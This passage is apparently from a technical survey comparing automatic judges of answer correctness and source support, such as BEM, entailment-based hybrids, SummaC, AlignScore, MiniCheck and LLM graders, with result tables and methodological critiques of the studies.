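Bulian and colleagues trained BERT on 9,090 of the rated examples and called the result BEM, for BERT matching. It reads the candidate, the reference and the question as one input and outputs the probability that the candidate is equivalent to the reference. On test examples from passages not in the training data, BEM's accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 76.0% for token F1 with a threshold of 0.5. Its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for token F1.

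About half of that lead in accuracy came from F1's poorly chosen threshold. When the researchers tuned the threshold on the training data, F1's accuracy rose to 82.9%. BERTScore stayed at about 71% after the same tuning, and BLEURT reached 73.0% with a threshold of 0.5. BEM also had the advantage of training on the same rating instructions and kind of question as in the test, while the other metrics had at most a threshold to tune.

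A version of BEM made symmetric, so that the order of the two answers no longer mattered, was 84.6% accurate, about five points worse than the original. On answers from one of the systems, BEM's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.3% without the question, and to 89.5% with the whole passage added. Bulian and colleagues suggest that few training examples needed the passage and that most of its text was irrelevant.

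BEM changed the absolute scores of systems more than their ranking. The table gives the percentage of SQuAD questions that each of three systems answered correctly, according to each method.

| Method | BiDAF | XLNet | Luke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 71.6 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| Token F1 | 80.8 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| BEM | 84.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| People | 83.3 | 96.7 | 96.8 |

All four methods rank the systems in the same order, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer BEM for ranking alone. Exact match underestimates how often a system is right by 7 to 12 points, while BEM is within 1.4 points of the human figure for each system. BEM is also less sensitive to the number of references. With one reference per question instead of about three, token F1 fell by about 7.5 points and BEM by about 4.

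How well BEM works outside SQuAD depends on the answers. Bulian and colleagues checked 300 answers to NQ-open questions themselves and agreed with BEM on 87%. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a benchmark of questions about photographs, reports 96% agreement between BEM and an expert on answers from a user study. But *CFMatch* (2024) analyses errors on a different reading test and criticises BERT-based judges that learned equivalence only from SQuAD answers.

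BEM's training answers were all phrases extracted from a passage. When Bulian and colleagues tested it on answers from generative models in a small experiment, it generally accepted those that added a more specific detail, such as a middle name or a precise date, even when nothing supported that detail.

### Ordering answers by entailment

Entailment can show whether an answer is more or less specific than the reference. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, combined each question and answer into a statement, then tested entailment between candidate and reference in both directions. A candidate that entails the reference contains at least as much information, and one that the reference entails contains at most as much. If both entailments hold, the two are equivalent, and if neither holds, the candidate is wrong.

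One question asks where the body best absorbs iron. The reference is "in the duodenum" and the candidate is "the small intestine". The duodenum is part of the small intestine, so the reference entails the candidate but not the reverse. The human judge accepted the candidate. Yao and Barbosa count such less specific answers as correct, following the labelling instructions for their data. A question that required an exact location would need a stricter rule, under which the candidate must entail the reference.

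Their data consist of answers from five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions (the source of NQ-open) and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. On Natural Questions, people were more likely to accept an answer at each step up the order. The odds of acceptance were 6.25 times higher for less specific answers than for answers with no entailment either way, 2.59 times higher for equivalent answers than for less specific ones, and 1.35 times higher for answers that added information than for equivalent ones.

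On TriviaQA the last step was reversed, and answers that added information had only 0.17 times the odds of acceptance of equivalent answers. That group had only 168 answers, but the result fits the known weakness of using the candidate as the premise, which lets false additions through.

These results are weaker evidence about small encoders than they seem, because GPT-3.5 both rewrote the answers and judged entailment in the main experiments. Yao and Barbosa also tested smaller models on Natural Questions, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to rewrite the answers and DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, to judge entailment. Averaged over the five systems, the GPT-3.5 version was 90.0% accurate and the smaller-model version 84.8%. Lexical match, which looks for shared words, was less than one point behind the smaller models at 83.9%, and a second human judge reached 96.2%.

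The comparison doesn't separate the two steps, so the loss could come from worse rewriting, worse entailment judgements or both. Ordering the answers is still a useful idea, but in this study its benefit depended mostly on a large model.

### Entailment plus a substring match

Balamurali and Cheng got much better results from a small entailment model in 2025. They chose 120 questions from each of five datasets: SQuAD, AdversarialQA (reading questions designed to fool models), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts), TriviaQA and MedQA (medical examination questions). Five chat models each answered all 600 questions, and the researchers call the resulting 3,000 answers DIVER-QA. Three people from a team of five judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority decided. Pairs of annotators usually agreed on more than 95% of answers, though some pairs fell below 90%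 on part of the data.

Their entailment model is a version of DeBERTa that other researchers had trained on 33 datasets. Balamurali and Cheng used it without further training, and also built a hybrid that adds a check for exact wording. With e for the entailment probability, and m equal to 1 if the reference appears word for word inside the candidate and 0 otherwise, the published formula is:

z = w₁·e + w₂·m

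P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

The hybrid passes an answer if P is at least 0.5, which happens whenever z is at least 0. Both weights should be positive, because e and m are both signs of a correct answer. But e and m are never negative, so with positive weights z is never negative either, and the formula as written passes every answer.

The hybrid rejected some answers in the reported results, so the program almost certainly included an intercept, a constant b added to z. Standard software for logistic regression, the method that set the weights, adds one by default. If w₁ were 5, w₂ were 2 and b were −3, an answer without the exact wording would need an entailment probability of at least 0.6, while an answer with it would need only 0.2. Balamurali and Cheng fitted the hybrid on 5,000 other HotpotQA questions but publish neither the weights nor an intercept, so anyone who wants to use it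 has to fit it again.

The next table gives their main results. They report accuracy, F1 and MCC for each judge. The last two columns, calculated from these three figures, show how many right and wrong answers each judge misjudged. About 2,186 of the 3,000 answers were right and 814 were wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy | MCC | Right answers failed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment plus substring | 84.5% | 0.660 | 17% | 12% |
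| Entailment alone | 83.6% | 0.654 | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 0.641 | 18% | 13% |
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.555 | 13% | 32% |
| BERTScore, cut at 0.5 | 48.8% | 0.245 | 67% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 0.004 | 37% | 63% |
| Token F1, cut at 0.5 | 28.5% | 0.073 | 98% | 0% |

A judge that passed every answer would be 73% accurate, so the useful differences are smaller than the accuracy column suggests. BEM is only about two points less accurate than the hybrid, but it passes nearly a third of the wrong answers, almost three times as many as the hybrid does. That would be expected from a judge that tends to accept unsupported detail, although Balamurali and Cheng ran another developer's version of BEM instead of Google's original. BEM did best on questions from SQuAD, which it had been trained on. The entailment model passes fewer wrong answers than BEM but fails more right ones.

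The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 89.9% for the entailment method, level with GPT-4o. The results table lists 84.5% for the hybrid and 83.6% for GPT-4o, and no entry is 89.9%. The table's lower figures are preferable because they are consistent with the F1 and MCC values beside them.

On those figures, the hybrid made about 27 fewer mistakes than GPT-4o on 3,000 answers. The two performed similarly, and the difference is too small to show that the hybrid is better. The sampling error for each accuracy is about 1.3 points either way, and probably more because groups of five answers share a question. GPT-4o also had to reply with a single 0 or 1. Under the same restriction, the small Llama model marked right and wrong answers as correct equally often, which Balamurali and Cheng attribute to the fact that it could not reason before answering. They did not test GPT-4o without the restriction.

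The poor results for token F1 and BERTScore come partly from the untuned threshold of 0.5. A correct answer in a full sentence has many words that the reference lacks, so its precision is low. Token F1 accepted only about 42 of the 3,000 answers, and all 42 were correct. A lower threshold would have accepted more, but these results don't show how well F1 would then have done. BERTScore, BLEURT and the lexical metrics also weren't given the question, while all the leading judges were.

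BLEURT's results need even more caution, because its F1 and MCC are identical to BERTScore's and its accuracy differs only in the fourth decimal place. Balamurali and Cheng explain that the two metrics gave different scores that fell on the same side of 0.5. That would be a remarkable coincidence for two different networks across 3,000 answers, and a mistake such as copying one metric's verdicts over the other's seems at least as likely.

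The entailment result is more secure, because the hybrid's MCC stayed between 0.642 and 0.673 for all five chat models, so its success did not depend on one model's style. The kind of question mattered more, with the leading judges over 90% accurate on SQuAD but only 65% to 74% on MedQA.

### An encoder trained on an LLM's verdicts

The largest study replaced human training labels with labels from a language model. In April 2026, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues collected answers from 36 open models on 15 benchmarks, of which six are multiple-choice, four ask for an answer from a given passage, and five contain mathematics problems. Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a language model from Nvidia, marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers trained a 210-million-parameter encoder on about a million of these verdicts, from seven of the benchmarks. The encoder reads the question, the candidate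 answer and the reference answer together.

They started from the usual way of scoring benchmarks, which has two steps that can each fail. First, a regular expression (regex), which is a text pattern, picks out whatever follows the words "Final answer:". A second program then compares the extracted text with the reference, by exact match for multiple choice, ROUGE-L for passages and a symbolic checker for mathematics.

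Both kinds of failure distort rankings. Qwen-3 32B fell 18 places on multiple-choice questions almost entirely because of the second step. Regex scoring put its accuracy 23.8 points too low, and only 0.5 of those points came from answers that the pattern failed to find. Llama-3 70B fell 13 places in mathematics mostly because of the first step. Replies without the required closing words accounted for 29.0 of the 30.4 points it lost. Some models also changed rank because others lost points. Google's Gemma-3 4B rose six places on multiple choice although its own score changed by only 0.3 points.

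On questions about a passage, regex scoring lowered the scores of almost every model. The three larger Gemma-3 models followed the format nearly perfectly but still lost 28 to 31 points, often because their correct answers were too long to score well on ROUGE-L.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts from the trained encoder and the other judges that matched Nemotron's. The figures for BLEURT, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 are simple averages over the benchmarks in each category. Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

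| Type of question | Regex | BLEURT-large | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 41.5 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Answer from a passage | 73.0 | 34.7 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 49.9 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 93.9 |

The encoder is much more accurate than regex scoring and about as accurate as language models 57 to 67 times its size. Having the language models reason before giving a verdict did not make them more accurate. JudgeLM, an older family of language models built for grading, did much worse. Its largest version, with 33 billion parameters, matched 66.6% of Nemotron's verdicts on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 98.5% for the encoder.

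With a cutoff of 0.5, BLEURT rejected practically every answer, so its accuracy does not measure how well it ranks answers. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the models answered 84.9% of questions correctly and BLEURT's accuracy was 15.1%, exactly the share of wrong answers. On the other benchmarks, its accuracy was also within a fraction of a point of the share of wrong answers. The trained encoder's accuracy, in contrast, hardly changed over a wide range of cutoffs, because its training had pushed most of its scores close to 0 or 1.

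Other checks suggest that the encoder learned more than the habits of particular models. Leaving four families of models out of the training data usually lowered its accuracy on their answers by less than a point, and the largest drop was three points. It also did well with a tenth of the training data, except on questions about a passage, where more data kept helping. When the encoder couldn't see the question, its accuracy in that category fell from 89.2% to 84.2%, while accuracy in the other two categories changed by at most 0.4 points.

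High accuracy on multiple choice is weak evidence of a judge's ability, because the judge mainly has to find a letter and compare it with the reference. Questions about a passage test more understanding of meaning, and on these the encoder's advantage depends on its training. It beat Gemma-3 12B by 1.2 points on HotpotQA and 8.2 points on SQuAD 2.0, which both supplied training examples, but trailed it by 1.8 points on CoQA and 4.3 points on DROP, which did not.

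That pattern matters because Nemotron supplied both the training and test labels. If Nemotron regularly makes a certain mistake, the encoder can learn it in training and be scored as correct for repeating it in the test, while a judge that gave the right verdict would be marked wrong.

Nemotron disagreed with the 11 human annotators on only 80 answers (2.5% of the sample), and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined these cases. A third involved answers that a person could reasonably judge either way, 19% were human reading errors and 17% were Nemotron's. With A for a judge's accuracy against Nemotron and ρ for the agreement between Nemotron and people, they estimate the judge's accuracy against people as:

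A(people) = (2ρ − 1)·A + 1 − ρ

The formula gives 87.2% for the encoder's 89.2% on questions about a passage. It assumes that the judge is as likely to agree with Nemotron when Nemotron is wrong as when Nemotron is right. An encoder trained on Nemotron's verdicts may break this assumption where an unrelated judge would not.

A cruder calculation avoids the assumption. If people and Nemotron differ on 2.5% of answers, a judge's accuracy against people is within 2.5 points of its accuracy against Nemotron. The gap between two judges could therefore be off by up to five points, if one judge's accuracy is 2.5 points too high and the other's is 2.5 points too low. The encoder leads regex scoring by 6.6 to 16.2 points, so it would still be ahead. It differs from the two language models by less than five points throughout the table, so the study does not prove which of the three agrees best with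 people. Scoring every judge directly on the 3,212 human judgements would be a better test.

### Tests with newer LLM judges

Recent LLM judges have agreed with people much more closely than GPT-4o did on DIVER-QA. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, compared several of them with human verdicts on 150 answers. All were more than 96% accurate, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, had an MCC of 0.946, compared with 0.641 for GPT-4o on DIVER-QA. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% to 100% agreement between an LLM judge and a human annotator on three types of factual question. The answers and labelling rules differ from those in DIVER-QA, so better judges may explain only part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that matching GPT-4o's performance when it replies with a single character is a modest standard.

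Two studies from September 2026 compared LLM judges with older encoder-based metrics. *VākQA* (2026) tested answers to spoken questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. Scores from Google's Gemini had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with human scores, while exact match, token F1 and BLASER-2.0, a metric based on embeddings, were all below 0.5. Another LLM judge, Gemma-3 12B, had a correlation of 0.81 but had trouble matching dates written in digits with the same dates written in words.

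*Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of Greek school examinations, shows that BERTScore compresses differences in answer quality. BERTScore gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer that the LLM judge scored at 0. It also gave Llama-8B an average of 66% on one set of examinations and Gemma-4-26B an average of 69% on another, while the LLM judge gave them 31% and 83% respectively. The LLM judge had faults too, and sometimes gave a wrong answer a quarter of the marks for effort.

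*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures in which an LLM judge's own knowledge interferes with its instruction to grade by the given reference. A small encoder stores less knowledge, so it might be more faithful to an unusual or updated reference, but it is also less able to match aliases such as Randall Flagg and Walter Padick.

BLASER-2.0 and BERTScore are the only encoder-based judges in these newer comparisons, and neither was trained on judgments of answer correctness. Studies have so far compared encoders that were trained on such judgments, or that use entailment, with GPT-4o and open models of up to 33 billion parameters. It is still unknown how these encoders would compare with the strongest LLM judges of late 2026 on the same answers and human labels.

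## Correlation studies of answers checked against a source document

Many answers have no reference answer to compare them with, because an article can be summarized well in many ways and people ask chatbots questions that no test-maker foresaw. If an answer is based on a document, a grader can still check it against that document. Entailment models suit this task because their only inputs are the document and the answer. Most studies use a yes-or-no verdict, so they merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "unsupported".

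A source can support an answer that is false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a passage stating that water has a smell. Given that passage, a judge that works as intended passes the false answer "water has a smell" and rejects the true answer "water is odorless". It also rejects a true answer about a drug's side effect if the leaflet omits it. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) adopted this strict rule of judging answers only against the source because judgements about the real world depend on what each person knows and believes.

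### From sentence pairs to whole documents

Because entailment models train mostly on pairs of single sentences, they often misjudge long documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example of a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the article. An entailment model given both full texts still put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

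They measured the problem on six datasets of news summaries, using balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported texts passed + share of unsupported texts rejected) ÷ 2

An entailment model trained on MultiNLI scored only 56.4% when given the whole article and summary, compared with 50% for a judge that passes everything.

SummaC instead splits both texts into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair. This produces a matrix with a row for each source sentence and a column for each answer sentence. With eᵢⱼ for the probability that source sentence i entails answer sentence j, and N for the number of answer sentences, the simpler version of SummaC computes:

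score = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxᵢ eᵢⱼ

Each answer sentence gets its highest entailment score against any source sentence, and the final score is the average over answer sentences. BERTScore's precision is calculated the same way, but with tokens instead of sentences and cosine similarity instead of entailment.

Suppose a report on a drug trial has three sentences, and the answer is "The trial enrolled 400 women. Two hundred women took the drug." The probabilities below are invented.

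| Source sentence | "The trial enrolled 400 women" | "Two hundred women took the drug" |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 400 pregnant women | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Half of the women took the drug and half took a placebo | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| The most common side effect was a mild headache | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest in the column | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The score is (0.97 + 0.12) ÷ 2, or about 0.55. The answer's second sentence is correct but scores low because it follows only from the first two source sentences together, and the entailment model is never given them together. "Three hundred women took the drug" is false, but it would probably score about the same, since no single source sentence supports or contradicts it. Both answers pass at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.6.

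Averaging can also hide an error in a long answer. If nine sentences score 0.97 and one invented sentence scores 0.02, the average is still 0.88. Honovich and colleagues suggest using the lowest sentence score instead, but warn that this rejects more good texts. In the trial example, the correct answer would score 0.12.

Taking the maximum also makes each sentence's score depend on a single probability in the matrix, and that probability may be wrong. The second version of SummaC therefore uses the whole column. It sorts the probabilities into bins of equal width and counts how many fall into each. With five bins, the first column of the example becomes [2, 0, 0, 0, 1] and the second becomes [3, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The program multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds the results to get the sentence's score, and averages the scores of the answer's sentences. Laban and colleagues used 50 bins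 and learned the weights from 10,000 examples, some of them with artificial errors.

On their six datasets, the trained version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, the simpler version 72.1%, and the best earlier method 69.4%. The trained version still can't solve the problem of the 200 women, because a column of low scores looks much the same whether the sentence is invented or needs two source sentences to support it.

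Splitting the source into blocks of two sentences raised the score only slightly, to 74.7%. The blocks don't overlap, so a claim that needs the second and third sentences still fails. Better training data mattered more when the entailment model read whole texts. It scored 72.1% after training on both MultiNLI and VitaminC, a set of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia.

### Larger chunks and harder training examples

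AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) compares each answer sentence with chunks of about 350 tokens. It keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these scores, as the simpler SummaC does. The two source sentences about the trial would normally fall into the same chunk, so the model could at least process them together.

AlignScore's training is also much broader. Zha and colleagues combined 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase detection and similarity. They treated every task as deciding whether the first text contains the information in the second. They trained a single network with 355 million parameters on all the examples, with separate output layers for yes-or-no labels, the three entailment labels and numerical ratings.

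In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) created training examples that a model can't solve by finding one matching sentence. They first had a language model divide a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. It then wrote a document that conveys all of these sentences. The claim and this document make a supported example. For an unsupported example, GPT-4 rewrote the document without one of the sentences and checked that what remained no longer supported the fact.

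A document might support the claim "Two hundred women took the drug" only through two sentences together, one about the 400 women and one about the half who took the drug. Removing the first leaves most of the document's words the same, but the document no longer supports the claim.

Another method started with human-written documents. GPT-4 summarised part of a document in one sentence, and the researchers then removed the document's sentences one at a time. After each removal, they checked which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported.

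The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. When Tang and colleagues trained AlignScore's network further on these alone, its balanced accuracy on their benchmark rose from 70.4% to 72.7%. The network's size did not change, so the gain came mainly from the new examples. Their best model was a version of Flan-T5, a 770-million-parameter network from Google with a text generator as well as an encoder. They trained it on the same examples plus 21,000 difficult entailment pairs, and it reached 74.7%.

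Chunking still causes errors when the evidence is far apart. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested this with Bespoke-MiniCheck, a later seven-billion-parameter model that can read long documents whole. They split the documents into 500-token chunks and looked at claims whose matching word pairs did not all occur in one chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10% of the verdicts on such claims changed from supported to unsupported. The opposite change stayed below 5% on every dataset.

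### TRUE and LLM-AggreFact

TRUE was the main early comparison across tasks. Honovich and colleagues combined 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims, and converted the human labels to yes or no. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. ROC AUC needs no threshold, and random guessing gives 50%.

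An entailment model with 11 billion parameters averaged 81.5% and SummaC 81.4%. A method that generates questions from the text and checks whether the source gives the same answers averaged 80.7%. BERTScore and BLEURT, with the source in place of a reference, each averaged 71.4%, and token F1 averaged 63.8%. Combining the three best methods raised the average to 86.0%, so they must have made somewhat different mistakes. All three did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens, even though SummaC was designed for long texts.

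The texts in TRUE are older than ChatGPT. The main benchmark now is LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues built from ten datasets, mostly of sentences written by recent language models. The sentences come from summaries of news, interviews and meetings, and from answers to search queries and experts' questions. People judged whether a document supported each sentence. The maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The overall score is the unweighted average of the datasets' balanced accuracies, so the 358 test claims in the smallest dataset count as much as RAGTruth's 16,371.

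*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that, as of 15 November 2026, the top five models on the leaderboard are what their makers call decision models. These models answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. The table compares two of them, both from Bespoke Labs, with older judges. It leaves out RAGTruth because the older results don't include it.

| Judge | Parameters | Balanced accuracy, ten datasets |
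|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simpler version | 60 million | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck on AlignScore's network | 355 million | 72.7% |
| MiniCheck on Flan-T5 | 770 million | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 (2024 test) | not published | 75.3% |
| Nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 76.7% |
| Nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 78.4% |

In 2024, MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4, and running it on the test set cost 24 cents instead of $107. Models under a billion parameters are now at least about four points behind the leader. They still do well on one dataset, AggreFact-CNN, where the encoder FactCG scores 70.1% and the six models with the highest averages score 63.9% to 67.8%. But that dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, so misjudging one lowers the score by almost a point.

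The ranking of the five leading models means little because their scores on all 11 datasets range only from 78.5% to 79.5%. GauntletScore, a product that Hobbs and Hinson sell, combines three models and also scores 79.5%, with a 95% confidence interval about two points wide.

### Small classifiers against LLM judges

Two studies from late 2026 compared decision models with frontier LLM judges on the same claims. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to Jev, one of the top five, and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, a difference well within sampling error. Jev cost about $0.05 per thousand claims, while Astra cost $8.93. Letting Astra reason more raised its score by only 0.3 points.

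Jev and Astra differed more in their errors. Of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev passed 46 and Astra passed 28. Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern on a sample of 2,992 claims. Two decision models each passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, while a frontier LLM they don't name was close to 80% on both. Balanced accuracy was 78.7% and 77.8% for the decision models and 79.6% for the LLM. Someone who wants to stop unsupported claims from reaching users has reason to choose the LLM, even though its balanced accuracy is only slightly higher.

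Neither study measured an encoder under a billion parameters. Do Rosario and Atef ran the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck but excluded the results because it scored so low that they suspected a problem with their own setup. How small encoders compare with the newest LLM judges therefore has to be inferred from separate tests.

Balanced accuracy also hides false alarms when most claims are supported. On RAGTruth, where 92% of the claims are supported, one of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested had a balanced accuracy of 85.8%, but slightly more than half of the claims it rejected were supported.

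Godbole and Jia also found that models with similar average accuracy can disagree about individual claims. Bespoke-MiniCheck and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 77.4% and 76.2% balanced accuracy, but on 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one model were rejected by both.

The same study compared how the judges ranked whole systems. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged about 26% of pairs of systems, and Bespoke-MiniCheck misjudged about 20%. Each time, the judge either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they showed. No judge reversed a significant difference. These figures are rough because each dataset covers only a few systems.

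Small models have the most trouble with claims that require several steps of reasoning. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) compared Bespoke-MiniCheck with OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in o1's prompt. On claims from LLM-AggreFact, Bespoke-MiniCheck had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 82.0, and o1 had 85.4. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data, the scores were 59.3 and 75.1.

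Training can narrow this gap. Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 claims that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles and added them to the training data of an eight-billion-parameter model. Its score on CoverBench rose from 58.5 to 66.0, and its score on claims from LLM-AggreFact barely changed.

### Text from newer models

FaithBench tests judges on summaries by ten language models from eight families, all current in 2024. Bao and colleagues took the summaries from the data behind the Vectara hallucination leaderboard and chose articles on which popular automatic judges often disagreed. The final set has 66 articles and 660 summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the passages in each summary that the article did not support.

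No judge did well. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, 57.7%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. Bao and colleagues deliberately left out most of the easy cases, so these figures don't show how the judges would do on ordinary summaries. Five of the judges helped select the articles, which probably lowered their scores. MiniCheck was not one of them, so its low scores are better evidence that the summaries are hard.

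In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the same judges on FaithBench and three other datasets. The table's first column covers summaries by older models such as BART and PEGASUS, and the others cover summaries by large language models. Each judge processed the whole summary at once, and the figures are balanced accuracies.

| Judge | Older summarisers | RAGTruth summaries | Meeting summaries | FaithBench |
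|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, 355 million | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck, 355 million | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |

AlignScore and the smaller MiniCheck did much worse on all three sets of newer summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck and GPT-4o did badly only on FaithBench, where the articles were chosen for difficulty. Newer text therefore seems to hurt small encoders especially.

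One likely reason is that newer models reword the source more and make smaller mistakes. Bao and colleagues had to add a tool to their annotation software that finds source sentences by meaning, because searching for the same words often failed. Godbole and Jia found that automatic judges reject many supported claims that share few word sequences with the source.

The length of the text being judged also affects results. When Tamber and colleagues used a language model to split each summary into separate claims, the smaller MiniCheck's average over the four datasets rose from 62.5% to 68.8%. Tang and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from splitting, but most of their claims were already single sentences.

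Human-annotated examples made LLM judges more accurate. For each summary OpenAI's o3-mini judged, Tamber and colleagues showed it the other nine summaries of the same FaithBench article, with the annotators' comments. Its balanced accuracy reached 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% without them. This method requires people to annotate several summaries of every article first, so it suits a fixed test set but not checking answers about new documents.

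Long research reports that AI agents compile from many sources may be even harder to check. In *DeepFact* (2026), a new checking agent judged 83.4% of claims from such reports correctly, 24.9 points more than the best traditional fact-checker. The same team built the agent and the benchmark, so the gap could be smaller on other benchmarks.

### Errors and disagreement in the labels

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes are mistakes in the human labels. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 examples on which their three best methods all disagreed with the human label, and found that 35 were mislabeled, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. Wrong labels are therefore most common among the hardest cases, which are also the cases needed to tell good judges apart.

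Seo and colleagues looked for such errors in 1,749 claims, most of them from LLM-AggreFact. They used four LLMs to flag doubtful-looking labels, and people then reviewed 344 claims. The reviewers judged 117 labels wrong and 159 claims ambiguous, together about 16% of the full set. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, Bespoke-MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models.

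That drop may exaggerate its weakness. People reviewed a label only if at least one of four LLMs disagreed with it, so errors that all four shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but the other LLMs may make similar judgements and so benefit from the corrections.

Many disagreements are about how much outside knowledge a judge may use. One ambiguous claim in the set mentions the "Red Devils", while the source mentions only "United". Readers will probably find the claim supported only if they know that the Red Devils are Manchester United.

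FaithBench has separate labels for borderline cases. "Benign" means the source doesn't support a statement but common knowledge does, and "questionable" means people may reasonably disagree. In 21% of the summaries by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the worst fault was benign. A grader who only wants to prevent false statements might accept those summaries, but they fail a strict test of support.

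The annotators agreed much less often about borderline cases. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were clearly supported or clearly faulty, but fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign summaries counted as supported. Both figures were calculated after the annotators had discussed their differences. When they worked independently, agreement on some batches was no better than chance.

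## Correlation studies of long and open-ended answers

Some questions, such as how to treat a migraine, have neither a short reference answer nor a single document to check against. To judge answers to such questions, researchers have mainly tried encoders that compare the answer with either the question or an example of a good answer.

People also agree less about long answers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to choose the better of two answers to questions from Reddit. The specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, but any two of them agreed only about 80% of the time. They often disagreed because they gave different weight to qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

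The table shows how often each method chose the answer people preferred. The first column covers 129 pairs judged by the specialists. The second covers 1,923 pairs of model answers from an earlier OpenAI project, WebGPT.

| Method | Specialists' pairs | WebGPT pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 68% | 57% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 53% |
| BERTScore | 57% | 51% |
| BLEURT | 62% | 54% |
| RankGen | 60% | 52% |
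| Encoder trained on preferences | 67% | 59% |
| Another person | 80% | 73% |

RankGen, an encoder that scores how well a text continues a given opening, is the closest of these to a relevance model. It did worse than choosing the longer answer, as did all three reference-based metrics. An encoder that Xu and colleagues trained on about 12,000 of the WebGPT preferences did about as well as choosing the longer answer. The sampling error in the first column is about eight points either way, so the order of the metrics there means little.

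### Ranking an answer among web pages

The most direct test of a relevance model as a judge of generated answers comes from Heineking, Probst and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Generated Answers*. Their method places the answer among web pages that people have already judged for the same question, and a relevance model ranks the whole set. The score, called normalized rank position (NRP), depends on the answer's rank r, counted from zero, and the number of judged pages |D|:

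NRP = 1 − r ÷ |D|

The researchers had 6,692 pages for 50 health questions, or about 134 per question. An answer that ranks above all 134 pages has r = 0 and scores 1. An answer with three pages above it scores 1 − 3/134, or 0.978. Using ranks also makes a pass mark unnecessary.

People had judged the pages for relevance, readability and credibility. Heineking and colleagues used these judgements to choose among six ranking models, and monoT5, a version of Google's T5 network trained on MS MARCO, performed best on all three. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "true" when prompted to classify whether a text is relevant.

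The formula makes no further use of the human judgements. It counts every page ranked below the answer, including pages that people found irrelevant. If 100 of the 134 pages were off topic, an answer that ranked above only those would still score 0.75.

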